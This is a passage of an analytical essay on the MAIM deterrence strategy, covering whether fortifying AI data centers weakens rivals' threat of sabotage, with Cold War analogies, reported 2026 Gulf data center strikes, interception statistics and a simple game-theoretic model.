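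| China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | 60% | The strategic logic is strong, but starting such attacks would be psychologically and institutionally difficult |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | China could do a lot of damage without nuclear weapons, and Americans would strongly prefer to avoid a major war |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that these pressures will slow AI development by at least six months. That seems too low by his own definitions, because the second step already includes the six-month delay, and the chance of completing the first two steps is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance of a delay followed by an American concession.

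Neither figure includes cases where deterrence works so well that China never has to attack. Delaney recognizes that possibility when he says the best American policy might be not to race visibly, but his second step requires attacks that cause a delay. His estimate is therefore a better guide to whether sabotage would force a concession than to whether the prospect of sabotage would prevent a race.

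Delaney also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back, so a change in the third step can affect the second. If strong defenses lowered the probability of both steps from 60% to 50%, the overall probability would fall from about 25% to 17.5%. That would be a real loss, though Delaney already thought this outcome unlikely even without them.

Premise 1 therefore looks weak as a description of late 2026. It could become true later if officials came to believe that a rival was close to a decisive advantage and that sabotage would prevent it. A state deciding now whether to defend a data center that will operate for many years still has to take that possibility seriously.

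### Threats that do not depend on reaching the data center

If a builder does fear sabotage and makes its data centers very hard to attack, its rivals could still threaten assets unrelated to AI, as the top step of the escalation ladder allows. MIRI thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on such punishment anyway.

Delaney mentions several other ways to apply pressure, including sanctions and proxy wars. At the extreme, China could explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would damage power grids and electronics over a huge area. Delaney doubts that American defenses could stop every warhead, and thinks the damage could set AI development back by years. A state could therefore still threaten a rival whose data centers are secure.

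It is hard to find a threat that is both believable and severe enough. States impose sanctions often, so a threat of sanctions is believable, but a government that expected its superintelligence project to bring permanent security might put up with them for years. An electromagnetic pulse attack would be severe enough for almost any purpose, but the threat is harder to believe because it would be a nuclear attack on a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

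Even a cyberattack could risk nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A vague threat can deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja showed with a similar warning, but in this case it may deter the saboteur.

Punishment also has to come before the superintelligence is finished, because a builder that gained a decisive advantage from it might be able to prevent any punishment afterward. Rivals would therefore have to act on incomplete evidence, which is the same problem they face with sabotage.

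Some alternatives still work by denial. A well-defended data center still needs new chips, and rivals could try to cut off the supply. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and interceptors around a data center in Texas would not protect a factory in Taiwan. But threatening the chip supply does little against a builder that already has enough chips, and a state that attacked Taiwan's factories might also cut off its own supply.

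Nuclear weapons could make losing the option of sabotage less dangerous. In a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a state that failed to stop its rival's project could still deter conquest. It would also have less reason to sabotage the project, which would undercut premise 1 as well as premise 3. But the state might still worry about losing conventional wars, and nuclear deterrence might not help against an AI that had escaped its makers' control.

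A builder can also use threats to protect its data centers. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects. The reader who defended MAIM in the comments on their essay calls this "effective hardening" and thinks it plausible, though destabilizing. A country could adopt such a policy without fortifying its data centers, so a ban on fortification would not by itself keep them vulnerable.

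Premise 3 is too strong, but a weaker version is reasonable. Rivals would have other threats, though most would be either milder than the loss of the project or more dangerous to carry out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. Defenses might therefore reduce overall deterrence less than they change which threats states rely on.

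### Cities, silos and weapons plants

Defending silos and defending cities had very different effects in the Cold War, so whether the ABM Treaty is a good model for data centers depends on what a data center most resembles. There are at least three possibilities, with different implications for defense.

| A data center resembles | An attack on it would | Defending it would | The comparison fits best when |
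| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A city | Punish its owner for something done elsewhere | Weaken the rival's deterrent | A rival threatens ordinary data centers to stop a separate project |
| A missile silo | Take away its owner's means of retaliation | Make a first strike less attractive | Armed forces depend on the site |
| A weapons plant | Stop a threat before it is complete | Give its owner more time to finish | The site hosts a project close to superintelligence |

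During the Cold War, cities were hostages. The Soviet Union could deter an American attack by threatening Chicago, but destroying Chicago would not have stopped American missiles already in flight. The data center that a MAIM saboteur wants to attack is itself the source of the danger. It would be a hostage only if the rival objected to something else. For example, a rival might threaten the data centers that run a country's banks and chatbots unless the government closed a secret research project. In that case McNamara's reasoning would apply fairly directly, and defending the ordinary data centers would weaken the threat.

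Even then, the hostages would be less equal than in the Cold War, when both superpowers had cities they could not bear to lose. A country with few data centers has few hostages of this kind for its rivals to threaten. A government can also replace a large data center, though slowly and at extreme expense, but it cannot replace the population of a city.

Mazarr prefers a comparison closer to missile silos. He writes that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD," because peace depended on both sides being able to retaliate after an attack, not on a constant threat to strike first. He would have the United States conceal, disperse, harden and actively defend parts of its AI infrastructure so that no one could expect to disable it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on Cold War stability in proposing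 to make AI systems more resilient. If data centers are like silos, defending them is reassuring because a rival has less to gain from attacking first.

This comparison works best for data centers that armed forces use in their operations. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likens the possible targeting of data centers that train and run military AI to Cold War target lists of airfields and silos. But a nuclear power that lost its data centers could usually still retaliate with its missiles. Mazarr wants states to be able to retaliate with a wide range of tools, so a state could have that ability even if some of its AI infrastructure was exposed.

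A missile in a silo also doesn't become more dangerous with time, but an AI project might, especially if it was approaching an intelligence recursion. Protecting the project could therefore allow a new threat to appear, rather than just preserve one that the other side already lives with. Mazarr thinks this worry is exaggerated, because superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when one country can impose its will. If he is right, protecting the projects does little harm. If progress is sudden, protecting them could shelter the kind of bid for dominance that MAIM is supposed to stop.

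Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage under MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program. By this comparison, a data center is more like a uranium enrichment plant, which is dangerous because of what its owner may later do with the product. An attacker wants to stop the work before the weapon is ready, and tunnels or air defenses give the owner more time to finish. Of the three comparisons, this one is closest to how MAIM is meant to work, and it supports the claim that defenses weaken the threat of sabotage.

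The comparison with missile defense provides less support for using the ABM Treaty as a model. The two superpowers already had nuclear weapons, and the treaty did not try to keep either from having them. States worried about a weapons plant usually ask for inspected limits on what happens inside. If they can get those limits, they have less reason to ask the owner to leave the plant unfortified. Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections, so the two approaches are compatible, but a promise not to fortify matters most when inspections are missing or unreliable.

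Part of the treaty's logic carries over to data centers. A superpower that left its cities open to attack gave the other side some evidence that it was not planning a first strike. Similarly, a state that left its data centers open to attack would give its rivals some evidence that it did not intend to finish a superintelligence against their wishes.

The argument that defenses encourage a first strike applies less well to data centers. A missile shield was most useful to a country that had already destroyed most of its enemy's missiles, so it could tempt its owner to attack first. Interceptors around a data center create a similar temptation only if the owner wants to sabotage its rival's AI and avoid sabotage in return. Otherwise, they mainly tempt the rival, which may want to attack before the defenses are ready.

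An observer may not know which comparison applies. One site can serve ordinary customers, support the armed forces and run AI research, and its owner can change the mix of work without altering the building. Soviet planners faced a similar difficulty in judging whether an American radar would protect a missile field or form part of a national missile defense. If a government said its new air defenses were meant to protect commercial cloud services, its rivals would have to decide whether to believe it.

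### Preventing a threat instead of avenging an attack

Strategists usually call an attack preemptive if it is meant to stop an imminent one, and preventive if it is meant to stop a more distant threat. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption, but sabotaging an unfinished AI project would often be closer to prevention.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation an effective threat, and they think all seven are either absent or in doubt for MAIM. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious line, and the victim can see it coming and identify the attacker. The victim's weapons are likely to survive and to reach their targets. Governments are unlikely to lose control of the weapons, and everyone understands the situation.

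Hendrycks and Khoja object that this judges a preventive threat by the standards of a retaliatory one. They are right about some of the requirements. A saboteur that intends to act before anyone attacks it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and it doesn't matter very much whether the victim can identify the saboteur. But the saboteur still needs to see what its rival is doing and to have a good chance of success, and both are harder for an AI project than for a missile attack.

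Waiting is also riskier with sabotage than with nuclear retaliation. A government can hold a nuclear threat for decades as long as its weapons survive, but it loses the threat of sabotage once the rival's project succeeds. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues point out that a state that reached superintelligence before being hit could then block the attack, which would give it a veto over the other side's strategy. The government threatening sabotage therefore has to choose when to act. If it acts too soon, it may start a war over a harmless project, and if it waits for certainty, it may lose the option.

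A threat of sabotage is in one respect easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Retaliation can't undo the damage from a nuclear attack, so an enemy may doubt that a country's leaders would carry it out. Sabotage could remove the danger that prompted it, which gives the saboteur a practical reason to go ahead. But the saboteur has to strike first, perhaps against a country that has only trained a computer program.

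*Superintelligence Strategy* combines prevention with deterrence. An early summary, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), describes states that "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects" and a resulting balance where "no power dares" try for a monopoly. If rivals can reliably wreck every dangerous project, prevention works even if the builder was never deterred. Deterrence, however, depends on what the builder believes before it commits to a project, and that belief may be wrong. A government that overrated its interceptors might go ahead with a project that its rivals could still destroy.

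## How far data centers can be defended

Premise 2 of the argument is that defending data centers materially lowers the chance that sabotage will succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to doubt this, because they think fortifying a very large data center would be ruinously expensive and a rival could disable the project anyway. They still want states to renounce such fortifications, because "rumors alone can spark fears" that a rival is about to gamble with everyone's security. If they are right about the engineering, defenses would alarm a rival without doing much to stop it.

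The engineering looks different for different attacks, and each defense works against only part of the escalation ladder.

| Defense | Attacks it makes harder | Attacks it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interceptors and jamming | Drone and missile strikes | Espionage, covert sabotage, cyberattacks |
| Reinforced buildings | Small drones, falling debris, intruders | Heavy missiles, strikes on outside power, cyberattacks |
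| Burial | Most physical strikes on the chips | Strikes on power and cooling at the surface, insiders, cyberattacks |
| Dispersed sites | Any attack on a single place | Large coordinated strikes, attacks through shared software |
| Spare capacity | Attacks meant to end a project | Theft, tampering that nobody notices, delay |
| Cyber security | Espionage, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks | Physical strikes |

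Deterrence depends on the strike success probability, q, which is the chance that a rival's sabotage stops a project before it gives its owner decisive power. This differs from the chance that a data center is destroyed, because work can continue elsewhere after a data center burns down, and hackers can ruin a project without damaging its buildings.

### Interceptors and jamming

Air defenses can use interceptor missiles against fast and distant targets, guns against slower ones nearby, and jammers to drown out the radio signals that some drones use to navigate or receive commands. Jamming uses no ammunition, but it doesn't affect weapons that don't need those signals.

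Even a good defense usually lets something through when the attack is large. Suppose a rival fires 20 missiles at a data center and the defense has an 80% chance of stopping each one. On average, four get through (20 × 0.2). The chance of stopping all 20 is about 1% (0.8²⁰).

| Chance of stopping each of 20 missiles | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through | Chance that four or more get through |
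| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 1% | 59% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% | 13% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | under 0.01% |

The defense would need to stop each missile with a probability of about 99.5% to have a 90% chance of stopping all 20. Firing two interceptors at every missile raises the chance of stopping each one from 80% to 96%, if the two attempts are independent. But that takes 40 interceptors, and there is still a better-than-even chance that at least one missile gets through.

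The last column shows why a site's toughness matters. A defense that stops 90% of missiles will fail 88% of the time if one hit is enough to disable the data center, but only 13% of the time if it takes four. Stronger walls and separate buildings can therefore make a mediocre air defense quite useful.

These figures are based on the assumption that each interception succeeds or fails independently, but real failures tend to happen together. A decoy that fools a radar once will probably fool it again, and a battery that has run out of interceptors can't stop anything else. Such a defense would stop everything more often than the table suggests, but it would also be more likely to stop very little.

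Defending a data center can be worth the money even when interceptors cost far more than the weapons they stop. A defender that fires two $4 million interceptors at a $40,000 drone spends 200 times what the attacker did. But TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) puts Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt AI data center in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and others, at $30 billion. Spending $8 million to save even one building there would be worth it. The owner of a superintelligence project might also need the defense for only a few years, whereas McNamara had to consider protecting cities indefinitely. The supply of interceptors limits defense more than their cost does, because a war can use them up much faster than factories replace them.

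Hendrycks and colleagues say that above-ground data centers cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles. The term usually refers to weapons that fly more than five times the speed of sound and maneuver in flight, which makes their path hard to predict. The United States, Russia and China are the most likely to use them well. Most of the weapons Iran fired at its neighbors in 2026 were less advanced, but they still put several data centers out of service.

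### The attacks on Gulf data centers

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against American bases and civilian targets across the region. On March 1, something struck a data center in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing division. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes the company's status page, which put the impact at about 4:30 p.m. local time. The impact caused sparks and a fire, and firefighters shut off the power, including the backup generators, so even the equipment that had survived stopped working.

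On the evening of March 2, AWS said that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). The company said the effects included structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). Banks, businesses and government bodies lost services. AWS expected recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved" (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

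Like Gulf states, Iran lost a data center. On March 11 a strike hit one in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for Iran's army and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a separate branch of the armed forces. According to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the strike disrupted soldiers' pay. The same day, a news outlet tied to the IRGC published a list of 29 technology sites in four countries that it called legitimate targets.

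W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* links a second disruption of AWS's Bahrain operations, later in March, to drone activity. Reports conflict about what happened next. On March 31 the IRGC threatened American technology companies in the region, and Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* dates a new strike on Amazon to April 1. On April 2 the IRGC claimed to have hit both Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026).

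Dubai's government dismissed the Oracle claim as fake news. On April 4 it acknowledged that debris had fallen on an Oracle building, which Lokmat Times' *Oracle Building in Dubai Internet City Sustains Damage From Falling Projectile Debris* (2026) describes as housing the company's office. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point lists a damaged Oracle data center among the war's results. The evidence for that is weak, so the incident probably shouldn't count as a successful strike on a data center.

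Fighting resumed in July after a ceasefire. On July 21 the IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain. Nobody had confirmed this when TechSpot reported it the next day, and the Bahrain facilities had already been offline for months. Satellite images later showed damage at two sites, in the towns of Askar and Zallaq. ICTbusiness, citing Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a nonprofit that monitors conflicts, reports strikes on Askar on July 18 and 21 and on Zallaq on July 24. The IRGC's claim therefore seems to refer to a real attack, but the visible damage is not enough to show that the hub was destroyed.

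AWS's recovery estimates kept getting worse. In March the company hoped to restore power and connections to the first site within hours. By April 30 it expected the work to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). On September 15 it said it could not restore its Bahrain operations or one of its three UAE zones, as Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported. It was replacing the equipment, but Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* notes that it gave customers no date for restoring service.

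Drones can therefore put an ordinary data center out of use for more than six months. In March, CSIS called the damage "moderate", which looks too optimistic given the later announcements. Some of the delay must be due to the war, since crews cannot easily rebuild under the threat of another attack. A superintelligence project hit during a long conflict would have the same trouble.

The attacks are less informative about whether sabotage can stop a superintelligence project, because these sites held bank records and company websites, and none was running such a project. Iran also had a different purpose. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the IRGC justified the March strikes by citing Amazon's support for the American military. That is closer to punishing an enemy than to denying it a new technology, and Iran could count the attacks as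 a success even if Amazon's customers moved their work elsewhere.

Iran is also much weaker than the United States or China. A great power could use more and better missiles, but it would have to reach targets much farther away than Bahrain is from Iran. The Modern War Institute points out that the United States and China will keep most of their data centers at home, where they have some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks." A great power could probably do more damage to a nearby data center than Iran did in the Gulf, but the Gulf strikes provide little evidence of whether it would be willing to attack one in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

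### What the interception figures show

The UAE lost these data centers even though its air defenses performed well by most standards. Its defense ministry published running totals, which Times of Oman's *UAE air defence intercepts 152 ballistic missiles, over 500 drones* (2026) reports for the first two days and Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 8 ballistic missiles, 26 UAVs* (2026) reports up to March 10.

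| Weapons fired at the UAE | Detected | Destroyed | Fell in the sea | Fell inside the country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drones, to March 1 | 541 | 506 | – | 35 |
| Drones, to March 10 | 1,475 | 1,385 | – | 90 |
| Ballistic missiles, to March 1 | 165 | 152 | 13 | 0 |
| Ballistic missiles, to March 10 | 262 | 241 | 19 | 2 |

The defenders stopped about 94% of the drones in both periods, and only two of 262 ballistic missiles landed in the country. But 35 drones landed there in the first two days, and two direct hits on AWS facilities were enough to cause lasting damage.

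Later official figures are harder to use. By March 31 the UAE had reported 433 ballistic missiles and 1,977 drones "engaged," according to Janes (2026), a defense publisher. "Engaged" means fired at, not necessarily destroyed. Bahrain's forces said they had destroyed 194 ballistic missiles and 523 drones, as GDN Online reported in April, but calculating a success rate would also require the number that got through.

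ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) lists 172 attacks on non-military infrastructure in six Gulf states between February 28 and July 30. More than 70% of them caused damage, and defenders intercepted only 49. In the UAE, 40 of the 49 attacks caused damage.

The UAE counted individual weapons, while ACLED counted attacks, each of which can involve many weapons. If Iran sent 20 drones at a refinery and the defenders had a 94% chance of stopping each one, at least one would get through about 71% of the time. That happens to be close to ACLED's figure, though the real attacks varied in size. ACLED may also miss some successful defenses, because when an interceptor destroys a drone far from its target, observers may not know what the target was and may not record an attack on infrastructure.

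The result per attack is more useful than the overall interception rate for deciding whether to defend a data center, because a company can lose its most valuable building even when the government stops nearly everything else.

The AWS data centers relied on national air defenses that had much else to protect. ACLED cites reports that American forces, running low on interceptors, let some weapons pass if they did not threaten US troops. Dennis Murphy, a Georgia Tech researcher quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026), describes commercial data centers as large and fragile, with no dedicated air defenses. A battery beside a data center would have a smaller area to cover and no competing priorities, so a defended site could well do better than AWS did. The UAE has since prepared air defenses around the Stargate site, according to Ynet's *Iran targets OpenAI’s $30B UAE data center, threatens ‘total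 destruction’ in warning*, and Golden Dome might one day cover sites in the United States.

It is less clear how long the improvement would last, since attackers also learn. By mid-July Iran was adapting its missile fire to American defenses, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026*.

### Reinforced buildings

Most physical protection at data centers today is meant for threats other than missiles. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes John Bekisz, a security consultant, as saying that missiles have "not been the top priority." Owners have worried more about car bombs and smuggled explosives. They install blast-proof windows, vehicle barriers and doors that resist forced entry, and some use robots to patrol the grounds.

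Perimeter walls, protection for servers and similar measures are fairly cheap relative to the rest of a data center. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, cites an estimate that they add 5 to 7% to the cost, or $1.5 to $2.1 billion for a $30 billion site. The estimate comes from a company that sells blast-proof panels, so it may be too low.

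Walls like these would help against small drones and debris, but a heavy missile would go through them. They would also make it harder for a saboteur to get in, which gives them some value lower on the escalation ladder. They don't protect the power lines, data cables and water supply outside the fence. Some large data centers use up to five million gallons of water a day, according to the Modern War Institute.

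A developer can bring some of these supplies on site. One proposed campus in rural Utah would have its own gas pipeline and a nine-gigawatt power station. That would make it less dependent on the public grid but also put an enormous amount of equipment in one place.

### Burial

Burying the chips deep enough would protect them from most conventional weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. They also expect severe cooling problems and think that expanding an underground site tenfold to hold more chips would be prohibitively difficult.

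Jones gives a milder estimate from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker-building company in Kansas. Hall says an underground data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot, about twice as much as one above ground. It takes over three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years for one above ground. The cheapest facility his firm has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker for $45 million, or a little over $800 per square foot.

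The estimates differ partly because Hall's clients mostly want small facilities, while Hendrycks and colleagues are considering the largest supercomputer in the world. Their total also includes the chips, which would be expensive wherever they were housed. Hall prices a shelter the size of a city block at about $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers. If a gigawatt site needed 20 times as much floor space, the shelter would cost $4 billion at the same rate, well below the $30 billion for the whole of Stargate UAE. A very large cavern might cost more per square foot, but the shelter is still unlikely to be the main expense.

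Money is also less of an obstacle than it was when *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in early 2025. Haranas reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026. Anthropic's long-term computing commitments are larger. A total in the hundreds of billions would still be a heavy expense, but several companies are already spending on that scale.

Construction time is the better argument against burial. A data center that takes two years to build above ground would take six to ten years underground, if Hendrycks and colleagues are right. By then its design might be suited to obsolete chips, and a rival who built above ground might already have finished. Enemies would also have years to notice the digging and sabotage the site before it opened. If Hall's figure of just over three years held for large sites, burial would be much more practical. The UAE is now considering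 underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware.

Heat limits how well burial can protect a data center, however much the owner spends. A one-gigawatt site gives off as much heat as a million one-kilowatt space heaters. The owner has to move that heat to the surface and usually has to bring power down from there, so an attacker could still stop the work by cutting off the power or cooling. But the chips would survive, and the owner could start again after repairing the equipment on the surface. Burial can therefore turn the loss of a data center into a long outage. Whether that saves the project depends on how quickly the owner can make repairs and whether the attacker strikes again.

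### Dispersed training

A developer could divide the work among several sites instead of protecting one heavily. Training a single large model is harder to divide than most computing, because the chips must keep combining their results. In the usual method, each group of chips works on different data, and after every step the groups average the changes they have calculated for the model.

Long distances make this exchange slow. For a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, a full set of changes is two terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link that carries one terabit per second. If a training step takes ten seconds, the sites would spend more time communicating than computing. If they exchange results only once every 500 steps, communication adds about 0.3% to the training time, but the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make training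 less efficient. Developers can also compress what they send, with some risk to quality.

An intelligence recursion might be easier to spread across sites than a single training run. AI systems researching separate problems have little need to exchange huge files every few seconds, so a developer with 10,000 of them could place 1,000 at each of ten sites. If one site were destroyed, the developer would lose a tenth of its AI researchers. The largest experiments might still need one big cluster, and losing it would slow the project down.

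Dispersal helps less against an attacker who can strike every site. Suppose a developer divides its computing equally among five sites, and an attack on any one of them has a 90% chance of disabling it. An attacker who can hit only one site will remove 18% of the total on average. If it can hit all five, it will remove 90% on average, the same as if all the computing were in one place. But if the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing everything falls from 90% to 59%, so the developer has a 41% chance of keeping at least one site. Dispersal would also force the rival into a large-scale attack on many data centers, which Hendrycks and colleagues put at the top of their escalation ladder.

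A hacker might not have to break into each of the five sites separately. If they all run the same software, one flaw could give access to all of them, and the links between the sites are more possible ways in.

### Spare capacity

AWS divides each region into several "availability zones," which are separate groups of data centers, so that a fire or power failure in one does not affect the others. This works well when accidents happen one at a time, but an enemy can hit two zones on the same day, as Iran did in the UAE during the Gulf attacks. Customers who had kept all their data in the zone that AWS couldn't restore lost it permanently. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* treats this loss as evidence of the limits of backups within a single region.

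Backups farther away worked much better. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that AWS told affected customers to restore their systems from remote copies and move their work to places such as Europe or the United States. By September most of them had resumed operations in other regions, according to AWS. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that keeping copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data.

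An AI developer can protect its model in the same way. The weights of even a very large model fit on a modest number of disks, so a copy stored elsewhere can survive a missile that destroys the data center. Replacing the chips is much harder. One of Amazon's business partners told Haranas that "people don't realize how scarce the compute capacity" is, and few companies would keep tens of billions of dollars' worth of spare chips idle in case of war.

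A large developer can use the chips that serve its customers as a reserve. Suppose 30% of its chips run a superintelligence project and the other 70% serve customers. If an attack destroys the research site, the developer can move the project to the remaining chips. It would lose revenue, and the move would take time, since those chips may differ in type and be spread across many sites. A government that thought its survival was at stake would probably order the move anyway. To end the project, a saboteur might have to destroy most of the country's AI data centers, including those that only serve customers.

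This reserve costs nothing extra to build, a ban on fortifications wouldn't cover it, and it will grow as AI companies acquire more customers. Of all the physical measures, it probably does the most to limit the effect of sabotage to a delay, provided the developer has enough large sites outside the attacker's reach.

### Cyber security

Concrete and interceptors do almost nothing to stop espionage, covert sabotage or open cyberattacks, which make up most of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that a single unknown flaw in a phone or workplace messaging program is enough to spy on most AI companies. Tampering can also be mistaken for an ordinary fault in a training run.

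Developers can respond by separating the research network from the internet, limiting who can change a model, and checking current versions against older ones kept offline. These measures cost far less than a cavern, and a company can start on them right away. But they slow research by making it harder to share results, bring in outside software or work from home, and a developer in a race may resent the delay. Isolation can also fail, as it did when the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges that had no direct connection to the internet.

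Insiders are harder to guard against than bugs. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists patching known flaws as a "tame" problem, one with a clear solution, and countering insider threats as a "wicked" one. Someone who works on a model every day has legitimate reasons to change it. Closer surveillance would help, but it could also drive away researchers the project needs.

AI can help both attackers and defenders find software flaws, so the result depends on who looks first and how quickly the owner can make repairs. Suppose a developer's software has 100 serious flaws, its own AI finds and fixes 90% of them, and a rival's AI independently finds half of the total. The rival would still expect to have five usable flaws. If the developer fixed 99%, that expected number would fall to 0.5, and the chance that the rival had none would be about 61%. As with missile defense, stopping nearly every attack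 can still fail to protect the target, because one successful attack may be enough.

Assuming that the two sides find flaws independently probably underestimates the defender. Two AI systems with similar training may well find the same flaws, in which case the developer will already have fixed most of what its rival finds. A company close to superintelligence would also have some of the best AI for checking its own code, and could use a new model before anyone outside had access. That advantage would shrink if the rival stole the model or was only a few months behind.

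Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have a strong advantage in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Utilities often run old equipment that they cannot easily shut down to update, so they may be slow to fix flaws even after AI has found them. An AI developer can change its software in hours, but it still depends on the utility for power. AI could therefore make it harder to tamper with a model while making it easier to cut off the data center's electricity. This would hinder hidden sabotage most and give saboteurs more reason to use attacks that the victim is sure to notice.

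It is too early to say whether AI favors attackers or defenders overall. The faster it helps developers find and repair flaws, the less a rival can rely on methods such as spoiling a training run. But developers have to apply the repairs everywhere, including to the data center's cooling and power controls, and AI does not remove the risk that a trusted employee will help the rival.

### How the defenses combine

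A rival can use more than one method, so a strong defense against one may not lower q much. Suppose a cyberattack has a 60% chance of stopping a project, a missile strike has a 90% chance, and the rival is willing to try both. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 96%.

| Protection | Chance that the cyberattack works | Chance that the missile strike works | Chance that at least one works (q) |
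| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 90% | 96% |
| Better cyber security only | 20% | 90% | 92% |
| Air defense and spare sites only | 60% | 30% | 72% |
| Both | 20% | 30% | 44% |

How much a defense weakens deterrence depends on how far the rival is willing to escalate. Better cybersecurity cuts q from 60% to 20% if the rival will not go beyond cyberattacks, but barely changes q if the rival is ready to use missiles. These probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers.

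Premise 2 is therefore most convincing when the rival wants to stay hidden or avoid a war and the developer combines several defenses. It is least convincing when a great power is willing to attack many sites repeatedly, at least while developers rely on a few large data centers above ground. The quickest and cheapest defenses are cyber security, copies kept at distant sites, and the ability to move work between sites. Companies already have commercial reasons to want all three, so covert sabotage may become less reliable even if no government fortifies a data center.

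## How defense changes the decisions to build and to strike

A small model can show what happens as defenses lower q. One country, the builder, decides whether to start a superintelligence project. Its rival then decides whether to attack. Each government chooses the option with the best average result for itself. The numbers are made up, and only their relative sizes matter.

Let L be what the rival would lose if the project succeeded, and C what it would spend and lose by attacking, including losses from any retaliation. The rival attacks if qL is greater than C. Let G be the builder's gain from success, K the cost of the project, and D the extra harm an attack would do, such as deaths or damage to the power grid. A builder that expects an attack goes ahead only if (1 − q)G is greater than K + D. If it expects no attack, G only has to be greater than K.

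Suppose L and G are both 100, C is 20, K is 25 and D is 15. The rival will attack if qL is greater than C, which means q is above 0.2. The builder will risk an attack if (1 − q)G is greater than K + D, which means q is below 0.6. If q is above 0.6, the builder therefore holds back, which is what MAIM is meant to achieve. If q is between 0.2 and 0.6, the builder goes ahead and the rival attacks. If q is below 0.2, the builder goes ahead and the rival doesn't attack, since an attack would probably fail.

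### Why partial defense can be worse than none

| q | What happens | Builder's average result | Rival's average result | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | Builder holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Builder holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Builder goes ahead, rival attacks | 10 | −70 | −60 |
| 0.3 | Builder goes ahead, rival attacks | 30 | −90 | −60 |
| 0.1 | Builder goes ahead, no attack | 75 | −100 | −25 |

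The two countries' combined payoff is lowest when q is in the middle. One country's gain from a successful project is the other's loss, so these cancel out, leaving a combined loss of 60 from the cost of the project, the attack and the damage. When defenses are very weak, the countries bear none of these costs, and when defenses are very strong, they bear only the cost of the project.

A country could therefore spend a lot on defense and bring on an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In the earlier example of combined defenses, better cyber security alone left q at 92%, and air defense with spare sites left it at 72%. The builder would hold back in either case. Combining all of these defenses cut q to 44%, which is low enough that the builder might go ahead but still high enough that the rival might then attack.

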